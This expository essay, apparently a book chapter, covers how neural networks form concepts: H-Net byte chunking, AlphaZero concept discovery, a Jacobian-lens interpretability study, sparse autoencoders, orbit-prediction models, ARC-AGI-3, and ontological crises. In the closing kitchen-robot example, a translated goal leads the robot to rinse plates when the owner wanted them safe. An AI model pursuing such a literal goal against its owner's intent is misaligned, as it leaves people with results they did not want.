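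A byte-level model reads the raw bytes of a file, each of which has one of 256 values. This makes the input several times longer and requires more computation, so designers group the bytes. Some models use groups of a fixed size, regardless of where words end. Others start a new group at spaces, or wherever the next byte is hard for a separate program to predict.

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, describe H-Net, which learns where to cut while it learns to predict text. A small network turns each byte into a vector. H-Net then compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes, after a learned transformation, and calculates a boundary score:

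p = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A new chunk begins when the score is at least 0.5. A similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1, so the current chunk continues, while a similarity of −0.4 gives a score of 0.7 and starts a new chunk. A larger network processes only the chunks, and a decoder turns its results into predictions about bytes.

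A yes-or-no decision about where to cut the text is hard to train because a slight change to the weights usually doesn't change the decision. When a chunk's boundary is uncertain, H-Net therefore blends the chunk's representation with earlier ones, so that prediction errors can gradually raise or lower the boundary scores. Engineers still set a target for how much the chunks should shorten the text.

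H-Net's chunks averaged 4.5 to 5 bytes, about as long as ordinary tokens. With over a billion parameters, it matched a strong token-based model that used the same amount of computation and data. A version that also grouped the chunks into larger chunks matched a token-based model twice its size on standard tests. H-Net's gains over token-based models were larger for Chinese and computer code. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives the example of two levels that each shorten the sequence by a factor of three, which shortens it about ninefold overall.

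H-Net removes the token list, but the text still consists of characters that people invented. Even after it separates the word `whisk` from the rest of a sentence, the network has to learn which objects are whisks, as it would with tokens.

### Chess concepts that no person supplied

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a better test of whether a network needs human categories, because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It was given the pieces, the squares and the rules, but none of the patterns that strong players recognize. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations that emerged during the program's training.

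Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, which they wrote as a vector v. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered, and searched for a vector with few nonzero entries that satisfied

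v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity on the preferred line and z⁻ its activity on the worse one. Such a vector might represent something that the good plan increases and the bad plan doesn't.

Many vectors meet this condition without being useful, so Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach each one to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but usually chose different moves from the later version in positions where the concept applied. It trained on some of these positions and then tried others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test kept only vectors that AlphaZero's games explained better than human games did. It removed 27.1% of those left, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

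Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
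|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four went from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. All four studied the solutions, so there is no untaught group to compare them with. They may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

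The evidence is stronger that these directions are useful to another program, since the student improved on positions it had not trained on. They therefore meet much of the definition of a concept as a category that a system can use. It is less clear what the category contains. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, retreats, and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage. In another for the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move and then sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious why these two plans are examples of the same concept.

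### Concepts that a language model can name

Language models offer a way around this problem because they can produce words for some of what they represent. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the company's Claude models. They looked for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words, even when it isn't about to do so.

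The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activity affects the words the model produces from that point on. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to capture the model's general tendencies rather than its behavior in one context. The result is a direction for each token. If the activity points strongly in the direction for `spider`, the model is more likely to say "spider" where the word would fit.

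In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8" without mentioning a spider, but the lens showed `spider` in its middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of activity in the `spider` and `ant` directions and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Swaps like this on 50 prompts produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

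A planner can use the same symbol in many rules, and these directions have some of that flexibility. Swapping the `France` direction for the `China` direction changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

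The model's concepts stop working like a planner's symbols when the model does something routine. Given a passage in Spanish, the model named García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers replaced its `Spanish` concept with `French`, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage with the same replacement in place, it still wrote in Spanish. Its ability to write Spanish evidently depends on other activity in the model. In a perception-to-symbol pipeline, by contrast, changing `red_light` to `green_light` affects every later step that involves the light, because the reasoner has no other information about it.

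The activity that the lens can express in a few words accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer. The method also needs a token for each direction, although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases. It would therefore be a poor way to look for a concept with no common name, such as the faint sheen of slippery mugs.

The researchers compare these representations to a "global workspace", a theory of how the human brain makes selected information available for reasoning and speech, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Outsiders can't examine the inner activity of Claude models, so replication on open models matters. *J-Space*, an article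 by an outside author, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on such a model.

### How many features does a network have?

A *sparse autoencoder* can look for concepts without starting from words. It is a small network that takes the activity x of a larger network and rewrites it as a long list of *features*, most of which are zero for any given input. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from the active features. Training minimizes

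‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity, f is the list of features, and S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "rugby" or "Albert Einstein". The weight λ sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for simplicity, much as β did in the score that Shani and colleagues used for groupings.

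Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that can't be split further.

A network that represents three colours and three shapes illustrates the difficulty. An autoencoder with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If S counts the active features and both autoencoders reconstruct the network's activity perfectly, the penalty λS is 2λ with six features and λ with nine. Training a larger autoencoder therefore favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and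 "square" features, although the combined feature contains no extra information about the object.

Leask and colleagues trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and also examined two for a newer small model. When they moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoders had been incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

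Researchers trained a second autoencoder to break down the features of a large one. The feature for Einstein split into parts for science, famous people and Germany, and a less helpful part for words that begin with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of such parts chose the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the features.

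Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the number of features to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two small models, and they leave open whether another method could find a canonical set. The result does not mean that GPT-2 has no concepts. But an engineer who wanted to extract a planner's vocabulary from a network would still have to decide how finely to divide its activity, even if all large networks organized the world in the same way, as the platonic representation hypothesis predicts.

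### Good predictions without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without forming the concept a scientist would expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits of planets around a sun. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had already learned Newton's mechanics should have needed few examples.

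The network predicted forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that matched the predicted forces, and the resulting formula looked nothing like Newton's law, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. The formula also changed with the set of solar systems they tested. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of separate shortcuts for predicting orbits.

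They reached a similar conclusion about networks trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so a network that understands the game should treat them alike when it learns a new task about positions, and should be able to treat different positions differently. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next. That grouping is suited to predicting a legal move, but two positions with the same legal moves can have quite different arrangements of pieces.

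*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the Earth's distance from the sun, into 7,000 intervals. Each interval was a token with its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn the order of the intervals from the orbits, even that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. The map it learned was so rough that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, and the network could hardly use such a map to calculate a force that depends on distance.

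In a simpler test, Liu and colleagues found that errors in the map shrank with more data and grew with a larger token list. According to the formula they fitted, doubling the size of the list requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Unlimited data would eventually help, but a smaller token list helped much more.

They then gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to its training inputs to keep small errors from building up from one prediction to the next. When the network could use a long history of positions, it fitted an ellipse to them and used it to predict the next position, as Kepler might have done. When it could use only the most recent positions, its activity came to represent the gravitational force.

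This reply convincingly explains the failure, and it supports the view that general-purpose networks can form scientific concepts. But Liu and colleagues knew which concept they wanted. They limited the network to the recent past because Newton's mechanics needs nothing more. This limit is far weaker than building in the concept of force, and it would suit many other physical systems. Somebody studying an unknown system would still have to guess whether the limit applied, since the network predicted orbits both with and without it.

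### Games without instructions

The planet and Othello experiments test whether a network learned a concept that researchers already had. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an AI system can cope with unfamiliar environments. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

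The best AI system at the time of release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% according to the foundation's revised April figures. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The standard score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher score shows how much a system can gain from better use of its memory.

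Within six months of the March scores, it was wrong to cite them as proof that large networks can't handle new situations. To do well in a game that nobody has explained to it, a system has to discover which differences matter, which is much of what people want from a system that forms its own concepts. We can't tell from the scores whether a system invents new categories or recombines ones it learned from people, such as "key", "wall" and "door".

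The games also make perception easy. Their inputs are small grids in which every cell has a definite colour, whereas objects in a camera image can be blurred, badly lit or partly hidden. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that a system can find rules and goals, but much weaker evidence that it can find objects in raw sense data.

### New words for machine concepts

If a network forms a concept that people lack, people will need a way to talk about it. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem by showing grandmasters examples, which works for experts who can spend hours on a few puzzles. Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will resemble concepts people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

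In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) mainly propose that people coin words for useful machine concepts and for human concepts that they want machines to learn precisely. To teach a language model a new word, they add a token and train only the vector that represents it. The training examples show how the model should respond when the word appears in a request. In small demonstrations, one new word let users control the length of an answer, and another made the model's answers more varied.

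These examples teach a model distinctions that people can already describe. It is harder for people to learn distinctions that a model has formed. Suppose the kitchen robot's network has a direction that becomes active for mugs the robot is likely to drop. Its engineers could call that direction `slithy` and use the word in rules, such as "carry `slithy` mugs with two hands". The owner could learn the word by handling a few of the mugs, much as the grandmasters learned from puzzles. But without varied examples, she might think `slithy` means "shiny", the kind of misunderstanding that can also arise in Steels's naming games.

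The concept's stability also matters. If engineers retrain the network, the old direction may no longer correspond to the same mugs, and the robot would then apply its rules about `slithy` to the wrong ones. Someone would have to teach the word again or find a new direction that matches it.

### When a goal loses its terms

A changing vocabulary causes a more serious problem when the robot's goal depends on it. An agent's goal may refer to states or objects in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one that lacks those terms, the goal becomes undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. A system with a fixed vocabulary avoids this problem, but only because it can't adopt the better model.

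De Blanc suggests looking for a mapping between the old and new models under which the same actions have matching results, and using it to translate the goal. Suppose the kitchen robot's old model has two states for a plate, `clean` and `dirty`, and its goal assigns 1 to `clean` and 0 to `dirty`. After getting a sensor that detects bacteria, the robot learns a new model with three states: `food_left`, `germs_only` and `germ_free`.

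| Action | Result in the old model | Result in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Serve food on the plate | `dirty` | `food_left` |
| Rinse a used plate | `clean` | `germs_only` |
| Wash the plate in very hot water | `clean` | `germ_free` |

Serving food makes a plate `dirty` in the old model and `food_left` in the new one, so the two states correspond. A hot wash likewise links `clean` to `germ_free`. But rinsing a used plate also makes it `clean` in the old model, and in the new one it leaves the plate `germs_only`, so the mapping has to count `germs_only` as `clean` too. `germ_free` and `germs_only` then both have a value of 1, and the robot will rinse the plates because that is quicker than a hot wash.

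The translation is consistent with the old model, but it may not be what the owner wanted. She asked for clean plates because she wanted them to be safe to eat from, and the old model could not represent the difference between clean and safe. If the robot had never rinsed plates, the old model would have no result for rinsing. `germs_only` could then count as either `clean` or `dirty`, and matching the results of actions would not settle which. The robot would have to ask her, and she could answer only if it could explain what it had found on the plates.
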